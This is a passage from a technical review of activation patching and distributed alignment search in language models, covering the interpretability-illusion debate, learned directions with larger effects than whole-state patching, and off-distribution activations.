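Makelov and colleagues illustrated the mechanism with a network that copies its input. For an input x, the three hidden units are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Unit h₁ is disconnected from the output and h₂ is dormant, so h₃ seems to carry the signal. The table shows the effect of patching from a run on x′ = 5 into a run on x = 1.

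| Patched part | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| equal mixture of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| whole hidden layer | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

For the mixture, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The coordinates along v are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds 4/√2 times v, which is (2, 2, 0). The output counts h₂ twice, so it rises by 4. A researcher who looked only at the output could not distinguish this patch from one on h₃, but this patch leaves h₃ at 1 and changes h₂ to 2, although h₂ is 0 on every input.

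Patching the whole layer also gives 5, because the layer contains h₃. In a transformer, however, a signal can bypass an MLP layer through the residual stream, so patching the whole layer shows whether the layer itself contributes to the signal.

### The direction in MLP layer 8

The MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 small sits between the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 and the name movers in layers 9 and 10. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP to the IOI task, so it was a good place to look for an illusion. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in the MLP's hidden activations at the last token, and another in the residual stream after layer 8.

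They used 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places, half for training and half for testing, and reserved one of the three sentence templates for testing. The sentences in each test pair differed only in the order of the names in the first clause, so a successful patch should give the repeated name the higher logit. The logit difference averaged about 3.3 before patching, and they measured its drop as a percentage of the original value. A drop of 100 per cent makes the two names' logits equal, and a larger drop puts the repeated name ahead.

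They also split each direction into a connected part and a disconnected part, and patched along each separately. For the MLP layer, the connected part lies in the row space of the output matrix and the disconnected part lies in its nullspace. Every direction in the residual stream is connected to some later component, so there they counted a direction as connected if it could directly affect the three name movers' queries.

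| Patched part | Drop in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

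Interchange accuracy is the share of patches that produce the expected answer, here the repeated name. The 2023 paper counts a patch as successful if the model predicts that name. The conference version, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), counts a patch as successful if it reverses the ranking of the two names. The numbers are the same in both versions.

Patching along the trained MLP direction reduced the logit difference by almost half, while patching the whole layer slightly increased it, so the drop can't come from position information that the layer normally passes on. Removing the disconnected part of the direction also eliminated most of the effect, even though that part does nothing alone. The derivation predicts this if the connected part is close to dormant. The two parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that gives the largest effect.

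Two further measurements supported this account. The disconnected part separated the two name orders much more clearly than the connected part. In normal runs, the MLP layer's output differed only slightly between the two orders along the direction that steers the name movers' attention. After the patch, this difference was large and had the opposite sign.

The position variable might need more than one dimension, so Makelov and colleagues repeated the test with 100-dimensional subspaces. Patching the subspace in the MLP layer lowered the logit difference by 62 per cent. They then split each of its 100 directions into a disconnected part and a dormant part, and patched the 200-dimensional subspace that contained them all. This patch copied the two parts from the other prompt separately, so a difference along a disconnected direction could no longer cause a change along a dormant one. It lowered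 the logit difference by only 17 per cent. In the residual stream, the same change left the effect about as strong (190 per cent before and 200 per cent after).

### Evidence for the residual stream direction

Makelov and colleagues regard the residual stream direction as a success for DAS. Removing its disconnected part changed the drop in logit difference only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent, and patching the whole stream gave 123.6 per cent. The 140.7 per cent also fits Wang and colleagues' formula for the S-inhibition heads. In that formula, reversing the position while keeping the name information takes the logit difference from 3.30 to −1.32, a drop of 140 per cent. The experiments used different prompts, so the close match may be partly coincidence.

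They found another direction without DAS by calculating which change to the residual stream would most shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. They averaged this gradient over many prompts and the three name movers. Patching along the gradient direction lowered the logit difference by 111.5 per cent. The cosine between the gradient direction and the DAS direction was 0.78. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and two random directions in this space would typically have a cosine of about 0.03. The S-inhibition heads were the only heads whose contribution to the DAS direction depended on the order of the names.

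The 2024 version argues that a direction in the residual stream can't be dormant and still affect the output, because everything passed on at that token position goes through the stream. This doesn't follow in general, since the three-unit network's hidden layer is also a complete bottleneck, yet h₂ is dormant and affects the output. The better evidence for this direction is that known heads write to it and other known heads read from it.

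### The same effect with random weights

If the trained MLP direction reflected something layer 8 had learned, it should depend on the layer's weights. To test this, Makelov and colleagues built an MLP with random weights that took the same residual stream as input, and scaled it so that its output had the same norm as the real layer's. They trained a direction in its hidden activations, computed the change in its output from patching along that direction, and added that change to the real layer's output. They kept the real layer in place because replacing it might have disrupted the model for unrelated reasons.

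The direction in the random MLP lowered the logit difference more than the one in the real MLP. This is strong evidence that the effect comes from the layer's place in the network. A layer between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers receives the position information, and its output can reach the name movers, so DAS can find a direction that passes the information to them even when the layer's weights are random.

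Makelov and colleagues therefore expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components. The output matrix can produce any vector in the residual stream, so some pattern of hidden activations will always produce the signal the later component reads. The hidden activations will usually vary with the signal the earlier component wrote. The layer's nonlinear step could destroy this information, but in every layer of GPT-2 small except the first, it mostly preserved the geometry of the activations, even within the nullspace.

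### Factual recall and rank-one edits

Makelov and colleagues also trained directions that change facts in GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts from eight relations, they trained a separate direction in an MLP layer at the last token of the subject. For the pair "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", the aim was to make the model answer "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. Patching along the trained directions often changed the answer, but patching along only their connected parts did not. Patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect on the difference between the two answers' logits. The difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine of about 0.9 with the disconnected part and about 0.4 with the connected part.

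These patches are closely related to Meng and colleagues' ROME edits, which change an MLP layer's output matrix W to W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For hidden activations x, this adds (b · x) a to the layer's output. Patching along v from activations x′ adds (v · x′ − v · x) Wv. Both interventions add a multiple of one fixed vector, so for any patch there is an edit that has the same effect at that token:

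a = (v · x′ − v · x) Wv, with b chosen so that b · x = 1.

The edit also applies at every other token, but Makelov and colleagues found that this made little difference to the results.

Going from an edit to a patch is harder because v must have length 1, which limits the size of the change. They therefore allowed v to have any length and replaced x with x − (v · x) v, which removes the need for a second prompt. In layers 20 to 35, this intervention raised the new answer's probability and disturbed the layer's overall output about as much as ROME did. Without the disconnected part of v, it raised the new answer's probability by less than a thousandth of the largest possible rise.

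A rank-one edit can read a disconnected direction that identifies the subject and write the new answer along a dormant one, whether or not the layer stores the fact. This could explain why the edits of Hase and colleagues worked in layers where causal tracing had not located the fact. Makelov and colleagues call only the inference that the layer stores the fact an illusion, not the edit itself, because editing is meant to change the model.

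### The reply and the faithful unit

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They mainly argued that the directions along which activations vary across inputs need not be at right angles to the nullspace of the next matrix. A representation that the model uses can therefore have a large disconnected part, so finding such a part is no reason to reject a direction.

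They supported this with the three-unit network. The direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1), and the output weights are (0, 2, 1). The connected part of h₃ is its projection onto those weights, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Putting this vector into the patching formula with x = 1 and x′ = 5 gives a coordinate difference of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. The patch adds 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16), and the output rises from 1 to only 1.8, whereas patching h₃ itself raises it to 5. h₃ would therefore also count as an illusion by the test that had exposed the MLP direction, even though h₃ evidently carries the signal.

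However, the 1.8 depends on the vector's length. The projection has a length of about 0.45, while the patching formula assumes a length of 1. Makelov and colleagues patched along the line that the connected part defines, and Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the vector to length 1. They expected rescaling to increase the loss, but here it removes the loss. The rescaled vector is about (0, 0.89, 0.45), so the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the output is 5.

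The rescaled test rejects neither h₃ nor the mixture of h₁ and h₂. The network has only one output, so the connected part of every effective direction lies on the same line and gives the same result. Without rescaling, the mixture gives 2.6 and would look more faithful than h₃. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't identify the faithful unit in this network, although their number doesn't apply to the test as Makelov and colleagues ran it. The MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 768 outputs, so directions can have quite different connected parts, and the test is more informative there.

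### Whether 4.2 per cent is a failure

The reply's second objection is that the IOI effect is too small. Wu and colleagues judge an explanation by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the model gives the answer the hypothesised algorithm predicts. The MLP direction scored 4.2 per cent, while the model solves about 92 per cent of the prompts. In earlier work on the language model Alpaca, the same group found accuracies of around 85 per cent. They consider 4.2 per cent a failure to find any relevant structure, which would mean that DAS had not misled anyone.

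They also argue that a percentage drop in logit difference can be large when nothing important has changed. If a patch lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50 per cent. The IOI result is different because the average logit difference there was about 3.3, and a 46.7 per cent drop reduces the odds in favour of the right name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components usually share a signal, so a single component may matter a lot even if it can't reverse the answer alone.

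Wu and colleagues' own IOI experiments support that defence. They trained DAS directions at seven locations in each layer and measured interchange intervention accuracy at the last token. These are the results for layer 8.

| Location in layer 8 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Residual stream before the layer | 11% |
| Attention output | 48% |
| MLP input | 0% |
| MLP hidden activations | 4% |
| MLP output | 0% |
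| Residual stream after the layer | about 70% |

These results agree with the original experiment on both the residual stream and the MLP. The small difference within the MLP is also consistent with the dormant pathway explanation, since the nullspace exists only in the hidden activations, but 4 per cent is weak evidence.

Wu and colleagues then trained a direction in each attention head of layer 8 separately. Every head scored 0 per cent, including S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10. When they trained on all the heads except one, the score dropped most if the missing head was 8.6 or 8.10. But those two heads together scored less than 20 per cent. Wu and colleagues conclude that position information is spread over many heads.

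A low score can't show that a component is irrelevant, because heads that matter also score 0 per cent on their own. For the MLP layer, patching the whole layer is more informative than the 4.2 per cent. The comparison with the model's 92 per cent is also too strict, since even patching the whole residual stream reached only 54.8 per cent in the original experiment.

In layer 9, Wu and colleagues used the same approach to look for the correct name itself. Ordinary patching of the heads' outputs before the layer combines them scored 0 per cent, while a trained 20-dimensional subspace scored 13 per cent. Name mover 9.9 mattered most, but getting close to the best score took up to 11 heads. Training can find information that is too spread out for ordinary patching to detect, which is the main reason for using DAS.

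### Objections to the other evidence

The reply's criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to make the model return the other prompt's answer, so many directions will succeed and few will work for other facts. They propose training on many examples and testing on new ones. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 version that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. The IOI experiment avoided this problem by testing on a new template with new names, objects and places.

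The objection matters less for the link to ROME, because a ROME edit also targets one fact at a time. The argument depends only on an intervention succeeding in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

Wu and colleagues also warn against drawing causal conclusions from how activations are distributed, because an activation can track a concept without affecting the output. This warning applies to the comparison of how well the two parts separate the name orders, but not to the patching results. The reply does not discuss the random-weights test, which is the hardest result to reconcile with the view that DAS found something about layer 8.

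### The choice of basis

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that calling h₁ disconnected, h₂ dormant and h₃ faithful is artificial in the three-unit network, because the same network can be described with three other axes at right angles to each other.

| Axis | Coordinate for input x | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | x/√2 | √2 |
| (−1, 1, −2)/√6 | −3x/√6 | 0 |
| (−1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | √3 |

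In this description, the supposedly illusory direction is the first axis, and it carries the entire signal. The second axis is disconnected and the third is dormant. The network computes the same function under both descriptions, so its behaviour gives no reason to prefer either one.

Wu and colleagues use a different rotation, which turns only the first two axes. The output is then x − x + x, where the first term comes from the mixture of h₁ and h₂. Patching that term from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. In their view, the network copies its input in more than one way, and DAS has found one of the copies. They would treat any convincing cases found in real models as evidence of latent causal structure.

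The MLP layer could likewise contain two subspaces that both carry the position but whose effects cancel in normal runs. Patching along one of them would stop the effects from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely. Strong effects that cancel almost exactly should be rare, and the same explanation would have to hold for every MLP layer between two communicating components, as well as for the random MLP.

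Makelov and colleagues also argue that the boundaries between components restrict the choice of basis in a transformer. To make the MLP direction look like the natural carrier of the position, a researcher would have to mix the layer's hidden activations with the residual stream that bypasses it. They reasonably assume that such mixtures give worse explanations, because heads and MLP layers tend to do different kinds of work. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) summarises the reply as arguing that the verdict depends on the definition of causality.

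Much of the dispute is therefore about what the experiment is supposed to explain. A change along some direction in MLP layer 8 can alter the model's preference, and there is no illusion if the experiment is only meant to show that. But the evidence is against this layer having a significant role in how GPT-2 small normally passes on the position of the repeated name.

Despite their dispute, both sides locate the position information mainly in the residual stream after layer 8 and find little of it in the MLP layer. Wu and colleagues also accept that directions like the one in the MLP layer will be common. Atticus Geiger, the lead author of the original DAS paper, co-authored both the reply and the 2024 version of the paper it criticises. That version recommends running DAS in bottlenecks such as the residual stream and checking any direction by more than its effect on the output.

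### Later tests in the residual stream

Some later researchers have followed this advice. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) patches subspaces in the residual stream, and chooses them to be as independent of each other as possible instead of training them for their effect on the output. Researchers also now commonly compare patching a direction with patching the whole state, but a larger effect from the direction isn't enough to reject it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also had a larger effect than patching the whole stream.

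The same problem can occur in the residual stream. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, trained an intervention in Pythia-1B's residual stream that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the model preferred a singular or plural verb. English has no such rule, so the model should not have a mechanism for it. The intervention connected a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects to one that changes the verb's number. Sutter and colleagues regard the illusions Makelov and colleagues described as a special case of this problem. Their broader definition allows the model to use both directions, as long as it doesn't normally use the first to control the second.

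They used a slightly more flexible method than DAS. After the rotation, it can stretch and skew two axes, so a patch can read the coordinate along one direction and write the change along a largely different one. Ordinary DAS had some effect on verb number but could not produce the false rule consistently.

The second case is harder to recognise because the hypothesis is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B might store whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. Ordinary DAS had failed to find such a variable, but the more flexible method found a two-dimensional subspace that controlled the tens digit. Removing that subspace lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Other components might have compensated, as Sutter and colleagues note, but the result gives little reason to think the model needs the subspace for addition.

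## Learned directions with a larger effect than the whole state

Patching the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted as genuine changed GPT-2 small's output more than patching the whole stream did, even though the whole stream contains that direction. Directions trained with distributed alignment search (DAS) often have a larger effect than the whole stream, while directions computed from activations alone rarely do. Most of the extra effect comes from the training objective, so a larger effect isn't by itself better evidence that the model uses a direction.

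### Computed and trained directions for sentiment

Unlike DAS, some methods find a direction without testing how a patch changes the output. The difference of means is the average activation on one class of prompts, such as positive reviews, minus the average on the other class. A linear probe is a classifier trained to tell the classes apart from their activations, and its weights give the direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) does not use the class labels and finds the direction along which the activations vary most.

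Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, compared these methods on short reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They measured how similar the directions were in the first layer of GPT-2 small. They then patched along each direction in Pythia-1.4B, using real reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and templates with new adjectives. An effect of 100 per cent means that the patch moves the logit difference to its value on the review with the opposite sentiment. The effect given for each method is its best in any layer.

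| Method | Cosine with the DAS direction | Effect on templates | Answers reversed on templates | Effect on real reviews | Answers reversed on real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 1 | 109.8% | 100% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Difference of means | 0.87 | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| PCA | 0.80 | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0.02 | 0.4% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

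Tigges and colleagues concluded that the methods all approximate a single sentiment direction. The directions found by the probe and the difference of means were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The DAS direction had the largest effect, but the probe direction classified sentiment more accurately. GPT-4 labelled the words with the most extreme coordinates along each direction in GPT-2 small. The probe direction's classifications matched those labels for 89 per cent of words, compared with 86 per cent for DAS and 80 per cent for the difference of means.

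The direction's score of 109.8 per cent is odd because copying all of the layer's activations would score exactly 100 per cent. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the code patched the direction at every token position of a layer. Later layers depend on the prompt only through the activations at those positions, so copying all of them reproduces the other run.

The sentiment result is weak evidence of an effect above 100 per cent, though, because it rests on fewer than 30 test prompts. Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the code from three random starting directions and got an average of 114.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 85.0 to 137.4. Across seven models, the averages ranged from 79.0 to 198.8 per cent. The interval included 100 per cent in six models and was entirely below it in the seventh.

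### Why a part can have a larger effect than the whole

Let Δ be the difference between a component's activations on two prompts, and let w be the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that activation. Copying the whole activation adds Δ, which changes the output by about w · Δ. Patching along a direction d of length 1 adds (d · Δ) d, so it changes the output by about

effect of d = (w · d)(d · Δ).

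Now take a full set of perpendicular directions d₁, d₂, …, dₙ. Together their patches add up to Δ, so their effects add up to the effect of the whole:

w · Δ = (w · d₁)(d₁ · Δ) + (w · d₂)(d₂ · Δ) + … + (w · dₙ)(dₙ · Δ).

One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the effects of the other directions sum to a negative number. These equations are exact if the output is linear in the activation and are first-order approximations otherwise.

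For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the output is the first plus twice the second, so w = (1, 2). The activations on the two prompts differ by 5 in the first number and not at all in the second, so Δ = (5, 0).

| What the researcher patches | Change in the activation | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | (5, 0) | 5 |
| Direction (0.8, 0.6) | (3.2, 2.4) | 8 |
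| Direction (−0.6, 0.8) | (1.8, −2.4) | −3 |

The first direction has a larger effect than the whole state because it raises the second number by 2.4, although that number is the same on both prompts. The perpendicular direction lowers it back by 2.4. The −3 only undoes a change that the first patch introduced, so it isn't evidence of a mechanism that opposes the answer.

Patching along Δ itself gives 5, and so does patching along w. Every direction between them gives more, and the largest effect, about 8.1, comes from the direction halfway between. If θ is the angle between w and Δ, the largest effect of any single direction is

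½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole.

At 60 degrees this is 1.5 times the effect of copying the whole activation, and at 80 degrees it is about 3.4 times. At 90 degrees copying the whole activation has no effect, but patching along a single direction still can. If the output in the example were just twice the second number, copying the whole activation would change nothing, while patching along (0.8, 0.6) would raise the output by 4.8. The direction in MLP layer 8 worked in the same way, since a difference that does not itself affect the output changed something that is normally constant.

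The usual DAS training objective, cross-entropy, favours these in-between directions. The loss keeps falling until the probability of the desired answer reaches 1, and a model rarely assigns it a probability that high on the other prompt. The difference of means estimates the direction of Δ, so it has no systematic tilt towards w.

### Changing only the training objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this account in the residual stream after the last layer, at the last token. Only normalisation and the conversion to logits follow, so copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt. They used fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and kept 1,168 combinations of model and task.

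In 1,124 of these cases, a search found at least one direction with a reliably larger effect than the whole state. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded the whole state's effect in 1,096 of them. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole state, depending on the model.

They then trained DAS again from the same starting directions with a different objective, which penalised the squared difference between the patch's effect and the whole state's effect on each pair of prompts. The effects of the new trained directions differed from the whole-state effect by a median of 3.0 per cent. The models, data and starting points were the same, so most of the excess must have come from the original objective.

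The formula also predicted the largest achievable effect to within a median of 2.1 to 5.6 per cent, depending on the model. It uses the angle between the change in activation and the direction that the output reads, which had a median of 79.7 degrees on tasks with only two possible answers. Tanyel and Ayvaz could measure this angle before training any direction. They left out Gemma-2, which limits the size of its logits and fits the approximation less well.

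Some of the grammar tasks changed the noun as well as its number, pairing "senators" with "minister", for example, and this second difference in the whole state could have worked against the answer. But when only the number changed, DAS still had a larger effect than the whole state in all 84 combinations of model and task. Changing only the noun had no effect on average.

Testing on new prompts doesn't reliably remove the excess either. It persisted on new IOI templates in all 13 cases that used two names, though it often disappeared on other tasks when the test sentences had a different construction. With twenty names, no single direction had a larger effect than the whole state in any model, presumably because different pairs of names need different directions. Subspaces of 16 or more dimensions did have a larger effect in every model.

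### Places where only the trained direction has an effect

Earlier in the network, copying the state at one token usually has only part of the effect of replacing the prompt. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared copying the whole state with distributed alignment search (DAS) at 18,221 combinations of layer and token position in six models with up to a billion parameters. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than copying the state at 16,489 of these combinations.

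At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output but patching the whole state had no significant positive effect. This was true even when the researchers also copied the state at one other position in the same layer if that helped. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4 per cent of the effect of replacing the prompt, and nine in ten were below 43 per cent.

Much of the excess effect came from changes in attention. In one film review, copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B had 9 per cent of the effect of replacing the prompt, while DAS had 86 per cent. When the researchers held all later attention patterns at their values from the unpatched run, the DAS effect fell to 9 per cent. The direction DAS learned had made later heads attend more to the verb, which copying the whole state did not do.

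Across all the places tested, freezing attention removed 58 per cent of the total excess but only 10 per cent of the total whole-state effect. This kind of excess is harder to predict from gradients. At 4,894 places, at least one DAS run exceeded the maximum given by the first-order calculation.

The training target also mattered here. When DAS was trained to match the full effect of replacing the prompt, its effect still exceeded that of whole-state patching at most places, because patching a single position normally produces only part of the full effect. When it was trained to match the whole-state effect at the same position, its effect was close to that target.

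A direction can have a larger effect than the whole state without being trained. On the tasks other than IOI, the difference of means had 0.88 times the total whole-state effect and the average gradient had 0.93 times, but the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times, as the example with two numbers would suggest.

### What the CausalGym ranking measured

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared seven ways of finding a direction on 29 grammar tasks. One pair of prompts is "The author near the senators", which should be followed by "is", and "The authors near the senators", which should be followed by "are". They measured how far a patch moved the logit difference towards the other prompt's answer, took the value at the best position in each layer, and averaged these values over layers.

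They suspected that DAS might succeed partly because its training can produce almost any answer, so they added control tasks whose correct answers were arbitrary words, "dog" for one class and "give" for the other. Selectivity measures how much larger a method's effect is on the real task than on the control. The table shows the results for Pythia-1B, with ratios Tanyel and Ayvaz calculated from the published scores.

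| Method | Average score | Selectivity | Median ratio to whole-state patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 | 2.38 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 | 0.89 or 0.95, depending on settings |
| Difference of means | 3.17 | 3.09 | 0.78 |
| PCA | 2.07 | 1.78 | 0.46 |

DAS had by far the highest score but lower selectivity than the probe. Arora and colleagues attributed much of this advantage to DAS having access to the model's outputs during training, and they also found DAS effects in an untrained model. A control task adjusts the result for a whole task, but it doesn't show whether the model itself produces the effect at a particular place.

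Across the nine model sizes, the median DAS score was 2.1 to 3.1 times the score of whole-state patching. DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 112 of 1,740 comparisons. When methods were scored by selectivity, DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task only in the two smallest models.

Part of the gap between DAS and the computed directions came from an error in the released code, which swapped the token positions of the two prompts and so sometimes read the wrong token on 19 of the 29 tasks. Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected this in the five smallest models. On those tasks, the difference of means had scored 0.58 to 0.78 times as much as whole-state patching, and after the correction it scored 0.96 to 0.98 times as much. The probes rose to a similar level. PCA stayed low, and DAS still scored 1.9 to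 3.7 times as much as whole-state patching.

The correction and the comparison change what the ranking shows about the methods more than what it shows about the model. Arora and colleagues had used DAS to trace how Pythia-1B predicts "any" or "some" after "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed". They inferred that information about the negation moves from "No" to "that", then to "has" and then to "landed". Whole-state patching gave the same path.

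But DAS also showed a strong effect at "No" after the information had moved elsewhere. Between layers 6 and 8, patching the trained direction there had 1.1 to 1.4 times the effect of replacing the prompt, while patching the whole state had at most 0.06 times that effect. Someone who looked only at the DAS results could conclude that the model still relies on "No" in those layers.

### Flexible maps that fit an algorithm to any network

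DAS can only rotate the activation space before it swaps a coordinate. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues replaced the rotation with a more flexible map, a reversible neural network. The network maps activations to new coordinates, the researcher swaps some of them between prompts, and the network maps the result back.

They proved that, under a few assumptions, some map of this general kind can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that at each layer every possible output has some activation that produces it, and that the network has enough layers and neurons for the algorithm's steps. In effect, the map can identify both prompts from their activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and produce an activation that makes the network give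 that answer. The explanation would then describe a calculation that the map performs.

Their experiments also included networks that could not do the task. The algorithm for IOI had one variable, which recorded whether the sentence repeated its first or second name. The flexible maps fitted this algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights. In Pythia-410M, which started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map was almost perfectly accurate at every stage of training. A rotation's accuracy followed the model's own performance much more closely.

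The flexible map's accuracy was low when the training and test prompts had no names in common. The proof establishes that a suitable map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that a researcher can use limited data to learn one that works on new prompts.

A single linear direction has far less freedom than a neural network, and it can only use a difference that exists between the two activations. Patching it can still have a larger effect than patching the whole state, because the patch can carry that difference into a part of the activation where the prompts barely differ. Restricting the map to rotations therefore avoids the proof's conclusion but does not rule out these larger effects.

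The excess may also explain why Sutter, Minder and colleagues sometimes got higher accuracy with a linear map than the model had on the task, although they suggested that the map might have learned part of the task itself. Suppose, for example, that the logit difference in favour of the second prompt's right answer is −3 on the first prompt and −0.2 on the second. The model gets the second prompt wrong, and copying its whole state into the first prompt reproduces the mistake. A direction with twice the whole-state effect would move the logit difference from −3 to 2.6 and produce the right answer. In the last-state tests by Tanyel and Ayvaz, DAS was significantly more accurate than whole-state patching in 555 of the 1,103 cases where it had the larger effect.

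### When a learned direction is still good evidence

A direction with a larger patching effect than the whole state can still be one that the model uses. The residual stream direction for IOI, for example, connects known heads. For sentiment, methods that did not use the model's output found similar directions, and Tigges and colleagues reported that ablating the sentiment direction removed 76 per cent of the model's above-chance accuracy in classifying real reviews. None of this evidence depends on whether the patching score is above 100 per cent.

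Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state alongside the effect of any learned direction at the same place. If patching the whole state has an effect, that place carries something the model uses, but a larger effect from the learned direction should not count as additional evidence. If patching the whole state has no effect, the learned direction's success shows only that intervening there can change the model's output.

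Comparing the effects of patching a learned direction and patching the whole state can't show which information matters, because whole-state patching copies everything. RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about cities and other entities, includes tests in which one fact has to change while the others stay the same. Whole-state patching is bound to fail these tests, but patching a direction or subspace might pass.

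Whole-state patching can also miss information that the model copies to several tokens, because the unpatched copies remain. Ablating one of two redundant heads can have no effect for the same reason. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched at most one additional position in their stricter comparison, so some of the 4,300 places where only DAS had an effect could belong to a larger group that the model does use.

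If two signals cancel within an activation, as Wu and colleagues suggested for the MLP layer, whole-state patching can't distinguish them from no signal.

Whole-state patching can also exceed 100 per cent when it covers only some positions. In two layers of Pythia-410M, copying the states at just the adjective and the verb of a review, without any training, had about 120 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole prompt. A learned effect at those positions should therefore be compared with 120 per cent, not 100.

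Matching the effect of the whole state doesn't prove that a direction is the right one either. In the three-unit network from the dispute over MLP layer 8, patching the supposedly illusory mixture changed the output exactly as much as copying the whole hidden layer.

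## Activations the model never produces by itself

In the three-unit network, patching the mixture of h₁ and h₂ gave exactly the right output but set h₂ to 2, although h₂ is 0 on every input. Such an activation is off-distribution, meaning the model does not produce it on natural inputs. If the result depends on how later layers react to such an activation, the experiment may be poor evidence of how the model handles ordinary text. But most of the common interventions produce off-distribution activations to some degree, so discarding every result that involves one would leave researchers with little evidence.

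### How common replacements create unnatural states

Suppose a component outputs (3, 1) after a singular subject and (1, 3) after a plural one, and the two kinds of subject are equally common. A later neuron adds the two numbers and outputs the amount by which the sum exceeds 5, or 0 if it doesn't. The sum is 4 on every input, so the neuron always outputs 0.

| Intervention | State | Distance from nearest natural state | Later neuron |
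|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) or (1, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | (2, 2) | 1.4 | 0 |
| Noise of (1, 1) added to the singular state | (4, 2) | 1.4 | 1 |
| Second number patched from plural to singular | (3, 3) | 2.0 | 1 |
| Zero ablation | (0, 0) | 3.2 | 0 |

The mean lies between the two clusters, where there are no activations. The patched state combines two common values that never occur together. Zero ablation moves the state furthest from the natural ones but doesn't activate the neuron, while the noise moves it no further than mean ablation does and activates the neuron. A neuron that responded only to sums below 2 would give the opposite result. Distance alone therefore doesn't predict the effect of an unnatural state, because the effect depends on what later components respond to.

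The activations of real neurons can also form two clusters. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) show a neuron in the language model RoBERTa whose activations have two peaks, neither at zero. But most of the attention neurons they examined had activations roughly symmetric around zero, so zero and mean ablation would be similar for them.

Replacing some of an activation's numbers with those from another prompt can nearly always create a combination the model never produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any convex set of natural activations, unless the set is a box whose edges are parallel to the patched coordinates. For example, if the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, taking the first number from (1, 0) and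 the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

Resampling a whole component avoids this problem within the component, since some prompt produces the inserted activation. But the activation may still conflict with the rest of the residual stream. Researchers usually consider zero ablation riskier than mean ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that circuits needed more components to perform well under zero ablation, and suggests that zeros push later components off-distribution. But the difference isn't universal. Rushing and Nanda found that all the replacements they tried for one last-layer head in GPT-2 small changed the normalisation factor by similar amounts.

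### Training the replacement value

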